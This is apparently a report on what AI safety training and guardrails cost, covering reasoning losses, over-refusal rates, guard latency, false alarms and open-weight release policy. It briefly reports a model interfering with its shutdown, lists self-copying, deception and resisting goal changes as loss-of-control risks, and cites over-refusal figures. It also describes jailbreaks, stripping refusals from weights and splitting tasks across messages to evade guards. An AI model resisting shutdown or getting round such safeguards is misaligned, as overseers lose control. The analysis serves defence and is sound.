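In Lee and colleagues' experiments, training on short refusals lowered reasoning scores by at most 4.7 points, far less than the 30.9-point drop Huang and colleagues found. One likely reason is that Lee and colleagues used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small number of extra ones. But the training also made Qwen3 8B refuse 37.6% of harmless prompts, up from 0.4%, even as its reasoning score rose.

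SafeChain improved the same model's reasoning score, but harmful answers on StrongREJECT rose from 4.5% to 39.0%. The reasoning gain is therefore no better as evidence that a model can be made safer without losing capability.

All the methods that Lee and colleagues tried raised Qwen3 8B's reasoning score, mainly because its GPQA score rose. Before training, the model had scored slightly lower on GPQA than the one half its size. That starting score may have been too low, in which case any training would have looked beneficial. Without GPQA, ThinkSafe's gain on this model shrinks from 2.3 points to 0.1.

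ThinkSafe caused no reasoning loss greater than 1.0 point. On Qwen3 4B, it reduced harmful answers on HarmBench from 38.2% to 9.6%, while refusals of harmless prompts rose only from 0.8% to 2.8%. Its largest reasoning gain, on the smallest R1 model, came mostly from the 30 AIME problems and may be partly due to chance.

Lee and colleagues explain the advantage by looking at how far safety training has to move a model from its existing behaviour. They measure this as Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they differ. For any prompt:

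total change = −ln(share of the model's own answers that are safe) + extra change from learning a different mix of safe answers

Suppose only 10% of a model's answers to some harmful request are safe. Making all of them safe requires a change of at least −ln(0.1), or about 2.3, whatever method the developer uses. For a harmless request where 99% of the answers are already safe, the minimum is 0.01. Any change beyond the minimum is avoidable, and it can be large if the developer trains the model to copy another model's answers.

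ThinkSafe avoids the extra change in behaviour on harmless prompts but adds some on harmful ones, because it gets its refusals by telling the model to refuse, and those can differ from the refusals the model would have given without that instruction. The formula measures a change in behaviour rather than a loss of ability, so it can't predict a mathematics score.

Swapping refusals between models gives more direct evidence. Lee and colleagues found that Qwen3 1.7B lost 22.6 points on reasoning when trained on refusals written by the 1.5-billion-parameter R1 model, and 0.5 points when trained on its own. The two models are almost the same size, so the loss can't have come from copying a much larger model.

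Xie and colleagues tried to reduce the capability loss by rewriting existing datasets, a method they call distribution-grounded refinement. They had the model rephrase the reasoning and refusals in its own words, discarded bad rewrites and trained the model on the rest. Training on the original DirectRefusal dataset lowered the average reasoning score of s1.1-7B from 57.8 to 18.5. Training on the rephrased version lowered it only to 48.7, and the model was nearly as safe (96.3 compared with 99.5). In another test with 600 examples, accuracy was 29.0% when none were rephrased and 66.4% when all were.

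Rephrasing may help partly because it replaces one repeated sentence with varied text, and not only because the wording is more familiar. It raised the score after training from 21.1 to 42.3 with R1-ACT, whose traces all follow the same three steps, but only from 40.7 to 44.1 with STAR-1, a dataset with more varied reasoning. This suggests that repetition causes much of the capability loss.

The exact scores are also doubtful, because Xie and colleagues limited each response to 5,000 tokens, including the reasoning trace. Before safety training, s1.1-7B scored 28.7 on one knowledge test, half the score of an ordinary Qwen model of the same size, perhaps because the limit cut off its reasoning. Such a limit could unfairly favor a method that shortens the trace.

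Training with rephrased refusals and a memory-saving form of LoRA raised the model's average safety score from 38.3 to 98.7 and its reasoning score from 57.8 to 59.2. With the original refusals, the same technique left reasoning intact but didn't improve safety. Training that changes a model very little will also leave its reasoning intact, so a stable reasoning score is evidence against a tradeoff only if safety improves.

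### The small tax that remains

Several better methods still seem to reduce capability slightly. In *RAPO*, Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) applied six safety methods to three models with 1.5 billion to 8 billion parameters. All 18 resulting models scored 0.2 to 2.9 points lower than the originals on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. If safety training had no effect, some should have scored higher. The comparisons aren't independent, because they share only three starting scores, but a small real loss is the most natural explanation.

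Wei and colleagues' method, RAPO, trains a model to reason more about safety when a request is more complex. On Qwen3 8B, it reduced the attack success rate on WildJailbreak from 62.3% to 7.4%. The model's MMLU-Pro score fell by 2.7 points, and the share of harmless prompts it answered in an over-refusal test fell from 99.2% to 90.4%.

Wang and colleagues made a model much safer without making it refuse more harmless requests. They gave it a document of 107 safety rules that it could consult when a request seemed risky, then rewarded it for refusing harmful requests and for answering harmless ones that sounded sensitive. On Qwen3 4B, the safety score rose from 65.7 to 98.9 while over-refusal stayed at 6.0%. The model still needs the rules document to work as intended.

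Wang and colleagues report reasoning scores for the original models only when those models had access to the rules. Compared with that baseline, the trained models scored 1.1 to 2.5 points lower on average, depending on model size. They also found no evidence that learning to reason about safety improves reasoning in general.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of how safety tests fail, argues against assuming that safety training inevitably reduces capability, and recommends measuring safety and usefulness together. The survey is clearly right about large losses, since the same model can lose 22.6 points or 0.5 depending on who wrote the refusals it was trained on. Most of a 20- or 30-point loss must therefore come from the training method.

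It is less clear whether the remaining loss of one or two points is unavoidable. The safety and reasoning gradients needn't conflict, so the loss isn't mathematically necessary. But small losses appear with many different methods, and most of the apparent exceptions are gains on short tests or involve extra reasoning training. For now, developers should expect a small loss and test for it.

### The computing cost

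Basic safety training takes little computing. Huang and colleagues trained their 32-billion-parameter model on eight Nvidia H200 chips in 10 minutes with short refusals (about 1.3 chip-hours) and in 15 minutes with SafeChain's longer ones (about 2.0 chip-hours).

A model may need fewer than 1,000 examples to start refusing. Xie and colleagues used ten to raise the average safety score of s1.1-7B from 38.3 to between 88 and 98, depending on the dataset. This supports the view that such models retain an unused ability to refuse. However, the resulting models also refused between 48% and 70% of harmless prompts.

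Safety training methods that preserve more of a model's reasoning ability take longer. For Qwen3 0.6B, ThinkSafe took 3.1 hours on two H100 chips, including the time to generate its examples, and the model scored 44.0 on reasoning. A standard form of reinforcement learning took 21.3 hours and produced a slightly higher score of 45.7, but the model was less safe. A variant of ThinkSafe that better preserves the model's answers to harmless prompts scored 45.5 and took 3.5 hours. Reducing the loss in reasoning ability therefore doesn't necessarily require seven times as much computing.

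Safety training costs more for larger models. Sun and colleagues used eight H200 chips for their smaller models and 1,024 Huawei Ascend 910B3 chips for R1. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4o to grade the answers during training. A small company that downloads a 671-billion-parameter model is unlikely to repeat this training, though it could easily afford the shorter training runs on a small model.

For developers who have just trained a large reasoning model, the computing needed to teach basic refusals is a weak reason to leave them out. Teaching a model to resist attacks while staying useful takes more work, mostly in choosing examples and testing the results.

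### From small models to the frontier

Most of these experiments used models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, and larger models may lose less capability. Lee and colleagues found that training on either short refusals or SafeChain did less damage to the capabilities of larger Qwen3 models. Xie and colleagues trained models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters on the same short refusals. On the three reasoning tests given to both, the smaller model lost an average of 47 points and the larger lost 26. Size made little difference with rephrased refusals, where both models lost about 9 points.

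The training process also affects how much capability is lost. Huang and colleagues added refusals to a finished reasoning model, whereas DeepSeek trained R1 on safety prompts together with other kinds of prompts. Frontier developers can mix in far more data, test intermediate versions and adjust the training when a score drops, so they would notice a 30-point loss long before release.

A capability loss of one or two points could easily go unnoticed, and it might be larger on work these experiments didn't cover. They mostly tested short questions with definite answers. Lee and colleagues, for example, used only single-message prompts and acknowledge that they haven't tested longer conversations or agents, though many people now use the strongest models in these ways. A model that becomes slightly more hesitant at each step could perform much worse on a task with hundreds of steps.

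To measure how much, if at all, safety training reduces a frontier model's capability, a developer would have to train two versions of the model, one with safety training and one without, and give both the same reasoning training. Outsiders can't make this comparison by testing a closed model with its filters switched off, as CAISI has done, because the trained refusals are still in the weights.

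## What guardrails cost to run

A guardrail doesn't change the main model's weights, so it can't make the model worse at mathematics the way safety training can. But it adds computation and delay to every request, and it will sometimes block a harmless one. The added computation and delay can be tiny. A small classifier takes about 8 milliseconds on a data-centre chip, and a probe that reads the main model's internal activity can add as little as 4 milliseconds. False alarms are harder to limit because most services receive far more harmless requests than harmful ones.

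### Small text classifiers

The simplest guardrails count words. A method called TF-IDF turns a request into a list of numbers, one for each word or short phrase, and gives more weight to words that are rare in other texts. A classifier such as a support vector machine (SVM) then learns from labelled examples which words suggest harm. Majhi, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran such classifiers on ordinary processors in *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* The cheapest transformer guard they fine-tuned for comparison cost 45 times as much per request as an SVM, and one built on Google's Gemma 2B cost 80 times as much. On attacks from familiar sources, their best word-based classifier came within one point of the Gemma guard's accuracy.

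Word counts miss a harmful request in unfamiliar words. An embedding model gets around this, at least partly, by turning a request into numbers that represent its meaning, so that requests with similar meanings get similar numbers. Ahmed, Borsha and colleagues (2026), in *Reflex-Guard*, used an embedding model with 33 million parameters, which produces 384 numbers for each request. The simplest of the classifiers they tried then calculates:

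chance of harm = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(w · x + b))

Here x is the list of 384 numbers, w holds a learned weight for each of them, and b is a constant. The guardrail blocks the request if the result reaches a threshold, 0.25 by default. Lowering the threshold catches more harmful requests but also blocks more harmless ones.

A third option is a small transformer trained to classify requests. LEG, which Islam and Surdeanu (2026) describe in *A Lightweight Explainable Guardrail for Prompt Safety*, processes the whole request at once, combines its tokens into a weighted average and uses that to label the request safe or unsafe. It also marks the words that indicate harm. On an Nvidia H100, a data-centre chip, the version with 22 million parameters took 7.8 ms per check, the one with 86 million took 8.3 ms and the one with 304 million took 14.6 ms. The three versions needed between 1 and 3 gigabytes of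 memory.

### Guard models

A guard model is a language model fine-tuned to classify text instead of answering it. It takes in a set of safety rules and the request, often along with the main model's answer, and outputs a short verdict, such as "unsafe" and a category. Because the verdict is only a few tokens long, most of the computation goes to processing the input.

*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) reports timings for three guardrail models on an RTX 3090, a gaming card from 2020. WildGuard (7 billion parameters) took 50 ms, Meta's Llama Guard 3 (8 billion) took 74 ms, and Google's ShieldGemma (9 billion) took 90 ms.

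### Guards that reason before deciding

Some guards write out an argument before giving a verdict. In *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter guard, Arbiter, to make the best case that a request is harmless and then the best case that it is harmful, in 24 tokens each. Arbiter then compares the two in another 40 tokens and gives its verdict. On one H100 this took 664 ms, compared with 67 ms for a guard that answered straight away.

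A language model writes its tokens one after another, so the delay grows with the length of the argument:

delay ≈ time to read the text + tokens written × time per token

GuardReasoner-8B, an earlier guard, writes about 285 tokens per check. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, measured its delay at 792 ms and cut it to 57 ms by training the model to gradually replace its written reasoning with internal steps. In each step, the model feeds its internal state back in instead of writing a word. The finished guard takes one or two such steps on average, then writes only the verdict. Its average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, rose slightly, from 84.0 to 84.9 out of 100.

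Written reasoning seems to add little accuracy for its cost. GuardReasoner-8B scored 83.6 after Liu and colleagues trained it further with written arguments, and 83.0 after further training with labels alone. The model had already learned from written arguments, so the comparison may understate their value. But Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B, which doesn't write out its reasoning, scored 84.5 in 64 ms.

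Nobody can read the compressed steps, which matters if a customer appeals against a block. Liu and colleagues trained a second model to write an explanation on request, which takes another 245 ms. The explanation can be fluent but wrong. In one case, an assistant said that digoxin, a heart drug, is not fatal. The guard labelled this dangerous answer harmless, and the explanation presented the label as factual.

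### Probes

A language model computes a long list of numbers for every token at every layer as it processes a request. A probe uses these numbers to estimate whether the request is harmful, so it doesn't need a second model to read the text again. Llorente-Saguer built probes from just 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests. For each request, the method takes the highest value of each number across all the tokens, and then calculates:

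direction = average for harmful requests − average for harmless requests

score = new request's numbers · direction

A high score means the new request resembles the harmful examples. If the main model is already processing the request, scoring it adds about 4 ms on an RTX 3070 Mobile, a laptop chip.

The probes were less accurate than the best guard models. At a threshold where 1% of harmless requests trigger a false alarm, a refined version of the probe caught 80% of harmful requests on average across 12 small models. Llama Guard 3 caught 93% and WildGuard nearly all. When Llorente-Saguer put requests in chat format and read the model's activations at the end, the probe's average rose to 91% on the four models tested this way. All these tests used single English messages, none disguised to evade the probe.

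Deployers who run open weights themselves can add a probe because they have access to the model's internal activations, which customers of a closed service usually don't.

### Why measured delays disagree

The delays above aren't directly comparable because they come from different tests. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (Sai, Wen and Chen, 2026) also reports tests of GuardReasoner, Llama Guard 3 and the paper's own compressed guard, CoLaGuard, with much longer delays.

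| Guardrail | How it decides | Delay per check | Hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probe | Main model's internal numbers | 4 ms extra | RTX 3070 Mobile |
| LEG, 86 million parameters | Small classifier | 8 ms | H100 |
| WildGuard 7B | Short verdict | 50 ms | RTX 3090 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Short verdict | 74 ms | RTX 3090 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | Short verdict | 90 ms | RTX 3090 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | Short verdict | 111 ms | H100 |
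| CoLaGuard 8B | Compressed reasoning | 342 ms | H100 |
| Arbiter 8B | Written reasoning | 664 ms | H100 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written reasoning | 4,408 ms | H100 |
| REALGUARD 8B | Compressed reasoning | 57 ms | Not named, batches of 8 |
| GuardReasoner 8B | Written reasoning | 792 ms | Not named, batches of 8 |

Llama Guard 3 was slower on the H100 than on the much cheaper gaming card, perhaps because Sai and colleagues used longer texts or slower software. Reported times for GuardReasoner vary far more. Islam and Surdeanu cite its developers' figures of 27 to 36 ms on an H100 for versions with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and they treat the comparison with LEG as fair because the chip was the same. But a model of this size can't generate 285 tokens one after another in 36 ms on an H100. The developers probably processed many requests together and divided the total time by the number of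 requests.

If a chip checks 100 requests together in 3.6 seconds, the average is 36 ms per request, which determines the deployer's bill, but every user waits the full 3.6 seconds. Liu and colleagues may have averaged in the same way, since they report the time per input in batches of eight. If so, users would wait about 6.3 seconds for GuardReasoner and 0.45 seconds for the compressed guard. These times are much closer to what Sai and colleagues measured for GuardReasoner and CoLaGuard.

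### The bill for a million checks

At the speed Islam and colleagues measured, a million checks with Arbiter would take about 184 hours on an H100. The guard that answers straight away would take 18 hours, and the middle version of LEG 2.3 hours. At an assumed rental price of $3 an hour, the checks would cost about $550, $55 and $7 respectively. Processing requests in batches would lower all three costs.

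The $550 for running Arbiter this way adds proportionally more to the bill when the main model is cheaper. A million answers of 1,000 tokens each cost $600 in output fees on DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash at off-peak prices, so Arbiter would nearly double the bill. On Kimi K3 the same answers cost $15,000, and Arbiter would add less than 4%.

The relative memory use of a guard also depends on the size of the model it protects. An 8-billion-parameter guard takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, which is around 1% of the size of Kimi K3. But the guard is more than five times as large as the smallest R1 model, which runs on an ordinary laptop.

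A deployer can save money by using a cheap check first and sending only uncertain cases to an expensive one:

average cost = cost of first check + share sent on × cost of second check

If an SVM costs 1 unit per request and a Gemma guard costs 80, checking every request with the SVM and sending a fifth of them on to the guard costs 17 units per request on average. But the first check can be confidently wrong. In tests by Majhi and colleagues, word-based classifiers confidently labelled 72% of attacks from unfamiliar sources as harmless. Sending a fifth of the requests in that test to a stronger model raised the F1 score only from 43.5 to 57.3.

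With a hosted moderation service, the deployer doesn't have to run a guard model, but users' requests have to leave the deployer's machines. Ahmed and colleagues put the network delay of these services at 100 to 300 ms, which is longer than most of the guard models above take to return a result.

### When checks can run in parallel

An input check can run while the main model starts working, as long as the service holds back the reply until the check has finished. The user then notices only the difference:

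added wait = guard's delay − time until the main model's first visible word, or zero if this is negative

A reasoning model with a hidden trace may work for several seconds before it shows anything, so users might not notice even Arbiter's 664 ms delay if the guard runs during that time. The deployer wastes some computation whenever the guard blocks a request that the model has already begun to answer. The model also shouldn't use tools until the check is done, because the service may not be able to reverse an action such as a wire transfer.

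The delay from output checks is harder to hide because most services stream answers, showing each word as the model writes it. Suppose a model writes 1,000 tokens at 50 per second. If the guard checks only the complete answer, the user waits 20 seconds before seeing any text. Checking after every 100 tokens cuts the first wait to about 2 seconds, but a guard that reprocesses the whole answer so far at each check processes 5,500 tokens in total instead of 1,000. It also has to classify unfinished text, in which the harmful part may not have appeared yet.

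Some services show the text immediately and remove it if it fails a check, as DeepSeek's filter does, but by then the user may have read or copied it. Another option is a classifier that rechecks the answer after every token and can stop it partway through.

### Traces and tool calls

Reasoning traces are often much longer than answers, so they cost more to check, and most of the guard models that Wu and colleagues tested were least accurate on traces. A trace may also describe a danger because the model is working out why it should refuse, so a guard that blocks every mention of harm would stop some correct refusals. Majhi and colleagues describe one set of specialised checks, LlamaFirewall, which combines a filter for injected instructions, an auditor for reasoning traces and a tool that inspects code without running it.

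Fixed rules are a sensible first layer for tool calls. A program can check each call against a list of permissions and block, for example, any payment without the required approval. This takes almost no computing and doesn't depend on how the request was worded. A guard model can then look for harmful calls that the rules allow.

Small delays add up in long tasks. If an agent makes 100 tool calls and a guard takes 74 ms to check each one, the task takes 7.4 seconds longer, or more than a minute longer with Arbiter. False alarms add up too. If the guard wrongly stops 1% of harmless calls, and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong stop in 100 harmless calls is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%.

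### Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers

The best-known test of a guardrail on a leading model is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Anthropic wrote a list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content, mainly about chemical weapons, and had a language model generate training examples from it. Anthropic used the examples to train one classifier for requests and another for answers. The answer classifier estimates after every token whether the complete answer will be harmful, so it can stop an answer while the user is still reading it.

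Anthropic tested the classifier system on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with 10,000 artificially generated jailbreak prompts. 86% of them succeeded without the classifiers and 4.4% with them. The classifiers increased the computing needed to run the model by 23.7%. They also raised the share of ordinary traffic that the model refused by 0.38 percentage points, which could be due to chance in that sample.

Artificial prompts may be easier to stop than a determined person. In a public challenge in February 2025, four of 339 participants got past the classifiers on all eight questions. The low refusal rate also depends on the classifiers' narrow scope, since a filter that covered insults, medical advice and copyright as well would have many more chances to block something harmless.

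A second version, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), was much cheaper to run. A probe on Claude's internal activity screens every exchange and passes only suspicious ones to a larger classifier, which reads the request and answer together. This added about 1% to computing costs, and the system refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. Majhi and colleagues also tried running a lighter check first, but theirs counted words, while this one draws on the main model's processing of the text. Anyone running an open-weight model could build something similar, though they would need good training examples and people to test it by attacking it.

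### How false alarms add up

Even an accurate guard can be wrong about most of the requests it blocks. Suppose one request in 1,000 is harmful, and a guard detects 95% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 1% of harmless ones. A million requests then include 1,000 harmful ones, of which the guard blocks 950. It also blocks 1% of the other 999,000, which is 9,990. Only about one blocked request in 12 is actually harmful:

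share of blocks that are correct = 950 ÷ (950 + 9,990) = 8.7%

Improving detection hardly reduces the share of blocks that are wrong. Even if a guard caught all 1,000 harmful requests, 91% of its blocks would still be wrong. Reducing the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would leave 999 wrong blocks, so nearly half of all blocks would be correct. A rate of 0.05% would leave about 500 wrong blocks.

Many guards have false-alarm rates far above 1%. Islam and colleagues trained a version of Arbiter on a dataset called WildGuardMix. It wrongly flagged 5.2% of harmless requests from real chatbot users (the ToxicChat dataset), 6.2% of those in WildGuardMix's own test set and 38.5% of those in a third dataset, AEGIS 2.0. A version trained on AEGIS 2.0 wrongly flagged only 13.5% of the same AEGIS 2.0 requests, so part of the 38.5% probably reflects differences in what the two datasets count as harmful. Even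 at a 5.2% rate, a guard would wrongly block about 52,000 of a million requests like those in the example.

The share of harmful requests a guard catches also depends on the harmless requests used to test it. Llorente-Saguer fixed the false-alarm rate at 1% and measured how many harmful requests each guard caught. ShieldGemma caught 80% to 95% of harmful requests, depending on the set, when the harmless requests were ordinary instructions, but only 15% to 31% when the harmless requests resembled harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a computer process.

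ShieldGemma gave these innocent questions high scores, so keeping false alarms at 1% required a higher threshold, which many harmful requests fell below. With only 250 harmless questions in the set, the 1% limit allows just two or three false alarms, so the exact figures are uncertain. But WildGuard still caught at least 97% of harmful requests in the same test, so the problem was with ShieldGemma. A hospital or security company whose users often ask alarming but legitimate questions should test a guard on similar questions before trusting a published detection rate.

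### What guardrails miss

Guards do worst on material unlike their training data. In tests by Liu and colleagues, Llama Guard 3 scored 99 on harmful requests from HarmBench, but 54 on requests from ToxicChat and 45 on one set of model answers. A deployer who had seen only the HarmBench score would greatly overestimate how well the guard works on other material.

Guards also have trouble when the text they check doesn't reveal the harm. On exploit-development tasks like CAISI's, a guard that checks only the request can't tell security teams from criminals, so it has to block both or neither. Someone can also spread a harmful task over several messages that each look innocent, and a guard that checks one message at a time will miss it. Most of the guards described here were tested on single exchanges in English, so their scores are a poor guide to how well they work in long conversations or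 other languages.

### Whether each model needs its own guard

Superagent compared Claude with three open-weight models and recommended tailoring guardrails to each model. This is plausible because the open models failed on different dimensions, so a guard could focus on each one's weak points. But Superagent did not test whether a tailored guard would catch more failures than a generic one.

The claim looks too strong for input checks. A request for a dangerous recipe is the same text whichever model receives it, and WildGuard caught nearly all the harmful requests in Llorente-Saguer's test without being built for any of the models involved. The guard's training data seems to matter more. When Islam and Surdeanu trained the largest version of LEG on AEGIS 2.0, it scored 87.5 on that dataset's own test, 79.0 on WildGuardMix and 70.0 on ToxicChat.

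How well a guard works also depends on the deployer's rules. Qwen3Guard-8B has a middle category for controversial content. It scored 83.7 on requests when Liu and colleagues counted that category as harmless and 76.5 when they counted it as harmful. On answers, it scored slightly higher when they counted the category as harmful. A generic guard that suits the model may therefore still be inadequate because it doesn't fit the deployer's users and rules.

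The case for a model-specific guard is stronger for answers and traces, since models differ in how they write and where they tend to fail. A fair test would compare a generic guard and a tailored one on the same model, at the same false-alarm rate and under the same attacks.

Probes are the only type of guardrail that clearly has to match the model. A probe that Llorente-Saguer fitted to the base version of Google's Gemma 3 caught only 18% of harmful requests on the chat version, while a probe fitted to the chat version caught 75%. Anyone using a probe should therefore retest it after each change to the weights and may have to refit it, which takes only about 200 labelled requests.

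## Safeguards after the weights are public

When a company runs an open-weight model on its own service, every request passes through a system the company controls, so a guardrail there can reduce the risk of harm. It can make a chatbot less likely to help a customer commit a crime or give a teenager dangerous advice, and an agent less likely to send money to a thief because of an instruction hidden in an email.

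A deployer's guardrail cannot stop someone from downloading the same weights and using them at home to plan an attack, because that person never contacts the deployer's service. Guardrails are therefore a poor answer to worries about open release. They are still useful, even though anyone can get the model without them, because most of the people a deployer needs to protect are its own users.

A guardrail may still reduce misuse overall, depending on what people do after it blocks them. Suppose 1,000 people want to misuse a model, and 900 of them try a company's service while 100 run their own copy. If the guardrail stops 95% of the 900, then 45 people succeed on the service and 100 succeed elsewhere, for a total of 145. But if a third of the 855 blocked people then find an unfiltered copy, the total rises to 430. Nobody knows the real proportion, because developers can't monitor what people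 ask a model on their own computers. It is probably lower for a model like Kimi K3, which needs a data-centre server, than for one that runs on a laptop, although some hosts rent out large models without a filter.

Deployers can also weaken a model's safeguards by accident. In *Beyond the Binary*, a report for the Centre for Future Generations, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) warn that well-meaning users can do this when they fine-tune a model for their own purposes, and that standard tests often miss the change. For example, a bank that trains an open model on its customer correspondence could end up with a model that refuses less than the one it downloaded. Because the risk is to the bank's own service, a guardrail would help, as would repeating the safety tests after training.

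### What a downloaded copy keeps

People can remove the refusals from downloaded weights, and they share the altered copies widely. Hugging Face listed more than 6,000 of these copies by May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, and more than 8,000 later that year, according to CBS News. These figures count listings, and several may be versions of one model. They don't measure how many people use the copies, or for what. Some uses are legitimate. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, told WXXI News that such models can help with security research and with catching criminals.

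Platforms can restrict access to models that someone has trained for harmful purposes, but that doesn't affect copies people already have. Licence terms are also weak protection. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that Meta's open models had been used for Chinese military purposes, although Meta's licence prohibited it. A licence may deter a company that worries about lawsuits and its reputation, but it is unlikely to stop a criminal gang.

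Once the weights are public, refusals, filters and licences depend on the cooperation of whoever holds a copy. Developers can also try to limit what the model can do by leaving dangerous material out of training, and such a limit depends less on that cooperation.

### Training without the hacking data

Refusal training teaches a model to withhold knowledge that remains in its weights. Filtering the training data aims to keep that knowledge out of the weights, so that a copy with its refusals removed is still less useful to an attacker. The attacker would have to add the missing knowledge, which should usually take more material and expertise than removing refusals. This matters for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro because FAR.AI's attacks got it to comply with up to 99.4% of harmful requests.

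According to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026), Moonshot removed cyber-related data from the text K3.1 Pro learned from and cyber-related tasks from its reinforcement learning, where a model practises and earns rewards. It kept the material for general coding. On Moonshot's in-house test of finding and exploiting software flaws, K3.1 Pro scored 81.0%, compared with 90.5% for a similar version without these measures.

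The filtered model scored 81% on the test, compared with 90.5% for the unfiltered model, so filtering doubled the failure rate but preserved about nine-tenths of the score. Constantin gives the previous model's score as 33%, which means filtering removed about a sixth of the 57.5-point improvement the unfiltered model would have brought. People who download K3.1 Pro get a much better hacking model than the one they could download before, though not as good as the one Moonshot could have released.

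Moonshot hasn't published the test, which makes the 9.5-point difference hard to interpret. Both scores would fit a test of 200 problems, with 162 and 181 solved, and the 95% interval for the difference would then run from about 3 to 16 points. The comparison also used a "similar" version, so some of the gap could come from other differences between the two training runs. Scores this close to the maximum can also hide differences in skill, because both models may solve all the easy problems. A harder test, such as the 41 browser flaws that UK AISI and CAISI used for Kimi K3, might show a larger effect or none. Outsiders can run such a test on the published weights, but they would need Moonshot's unfiltered version to measure the effect of the filtering.

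A more basic reason to expect only a modest effect is that hacking and programming overlap. Fixing a memory error and exploiting one both require understanding how the program handles memory, what input triggers the error and what happens next. K3.1 Pro also nearly matched Claude Opus 5.5 on command-line work, which makes up much of an attack on a computer network. Moonshot could remove more of the overlapping material, but at some point the model would become worse at the work most customers want it for.

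Filtering can also hinder defenders. Moonshot argues that open models improve security by letting more organisations inspect their own software, including old systems that get little attention. Defenders and attackers both need to find flaws first, so a model that has learned less about flaws will probably be less useful for these inspections too. Moonshot's test doesn't separate defensive use from offensive use.

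Moonshot says it aims not to release weights that extend "the absolute frontier of cyber capability". This is a modest promise, because the frontier includes closed models and advances whenever one of them improves. A release could keep the promise and still greatly increase what criminals can do with a downloaded model. Even so, Moonshot gave up some performance for safety that no customer had to pay for. Alibaba and Tencent have also released advanced models with reduced offensive hacking abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, a Bulgarian news report.

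### Whether biology is easier to leave out

Biology seems better suited to filtering. A model can program very well or answer tax questions without knowing how to make a pathogen more dangerous, so a developer can remove that material with less damage to the model's other abilities. WXXI News reports that, in early research, filtering out content related to making biological weapons reduced how often models gave information that someone could use for harm.

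That is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than scores for the same skill with and without filtering. A model may give harmful information less often and still give enough of it to someone who keeps asking. The reduction may also be in information that matters, or only in information that looks alarming. To find out, testers would need to check whether the answers are accurate and whether they help a person more than a web search would, as Tech Against Terrorism tried to do in its pilot.

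In biology, dangerous knowledge overlaps with medical knowledge. WXXI News quotes the *International AI Safety Report* as warning that features useful in medicine or research can also serve harmful purposes. A vaccine researcher, for example, needs to know how a virus enters a cell and evades the immune system. A filter that removed only weapons-related material would leave much of this knowledge in the model, while a broader one would make the model less useful to hospitals and laboratories. The case for filtering is stronger in biology than in hacking, mainly because fewer customers would notice the loss, but the evidence for how well it works is less exact than Moonshot's figures, which are themselves imperfect.

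### DeepSeek's conditions for releasing weights

A developer can also decide not to publish a model's weights. On 3 December 2026, DeepSeek set out how it will make that decision in the 12-page *DeepSeek AI Systemic Risk Management Policy Summary* on its website. DeepSeek says it remains committed to open weights, but it will now approve hosting and open release separately. A model cleared for its website and API will not automatically qualify for download, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

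DeepSeek's policy covers four risk domains: cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. Loss of control means that people can no longer reliably steer, change or shut down a model. This domain includes a model copying itself, deceiving people, resisting changes to its goals and seeking power (赵, 2026, *DeepSeek为开源划分“门槛”*).

In each domain, DeepSeek's testers have to answer three questions in order:

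1. What is the model capable of?
2. Does it tend to use that capability?
3. Can the safeguards available in this channel reduce the risk to an acceptable level?

*DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* (刘, 2026) reports that DeepSeek distinguishes a model that is merely able to deceive people from one that also tends to do so. This distinction makes sense for a hosted model but is less reassuring for an open one, because the people most likely to misuse an open model can change its tendencies. Assessments of deliberate misuse should therefore focus mainly on what a model with published weights is able to do. Its tendencies still matter for loss of control, because many ordinary users will run the model unaltered and would be harmed if it resisted shutdown.

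DeepSeek then compares the model with the strongest models anyone can download and the leading ones available only through a controlled service, and uses the comparison to place the model in one of three tiers.

| Tier | Capability in the risk domain | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Pass the applicable safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis, safeguards, testing without guardrails, consideration of a phased release, and committee approval |
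| L3 | At least equal to the leading controlled models | Red-line analysis that finds a documented safety margin, and committee approval |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable, and the safety margin is the distance between that line and the risk that remains after safeguards. DeepSeek sets a separate tier for each domain. A model with mediocre overall scores could be L1 for hacking and L3 for biology, and DeepSeek would withhold its weights because of the biology result alone.

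*刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek says it will prioritize safeguards that still work after release for its L2 models. Filtered training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's website would not. A phased release could mean hosting the model for a while before publishing the weights, so the developer can see how people misuse the model while there is still time to respond. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro less than two weeks after launching the model on its API.

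### Testing the model as strangers will run it

The most useful part of the policy is that DeepSeek will switch off the filters on its service and test the model again in all four domains. 程 lists this test only among the conditions for L2, but TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) reports that it applies to every model DeepSeek is considering for open release. Removing the guardrails can make a large difference. Concordia AI found that the August V4 Pro interfered with its shutdown more than three times as often without them.

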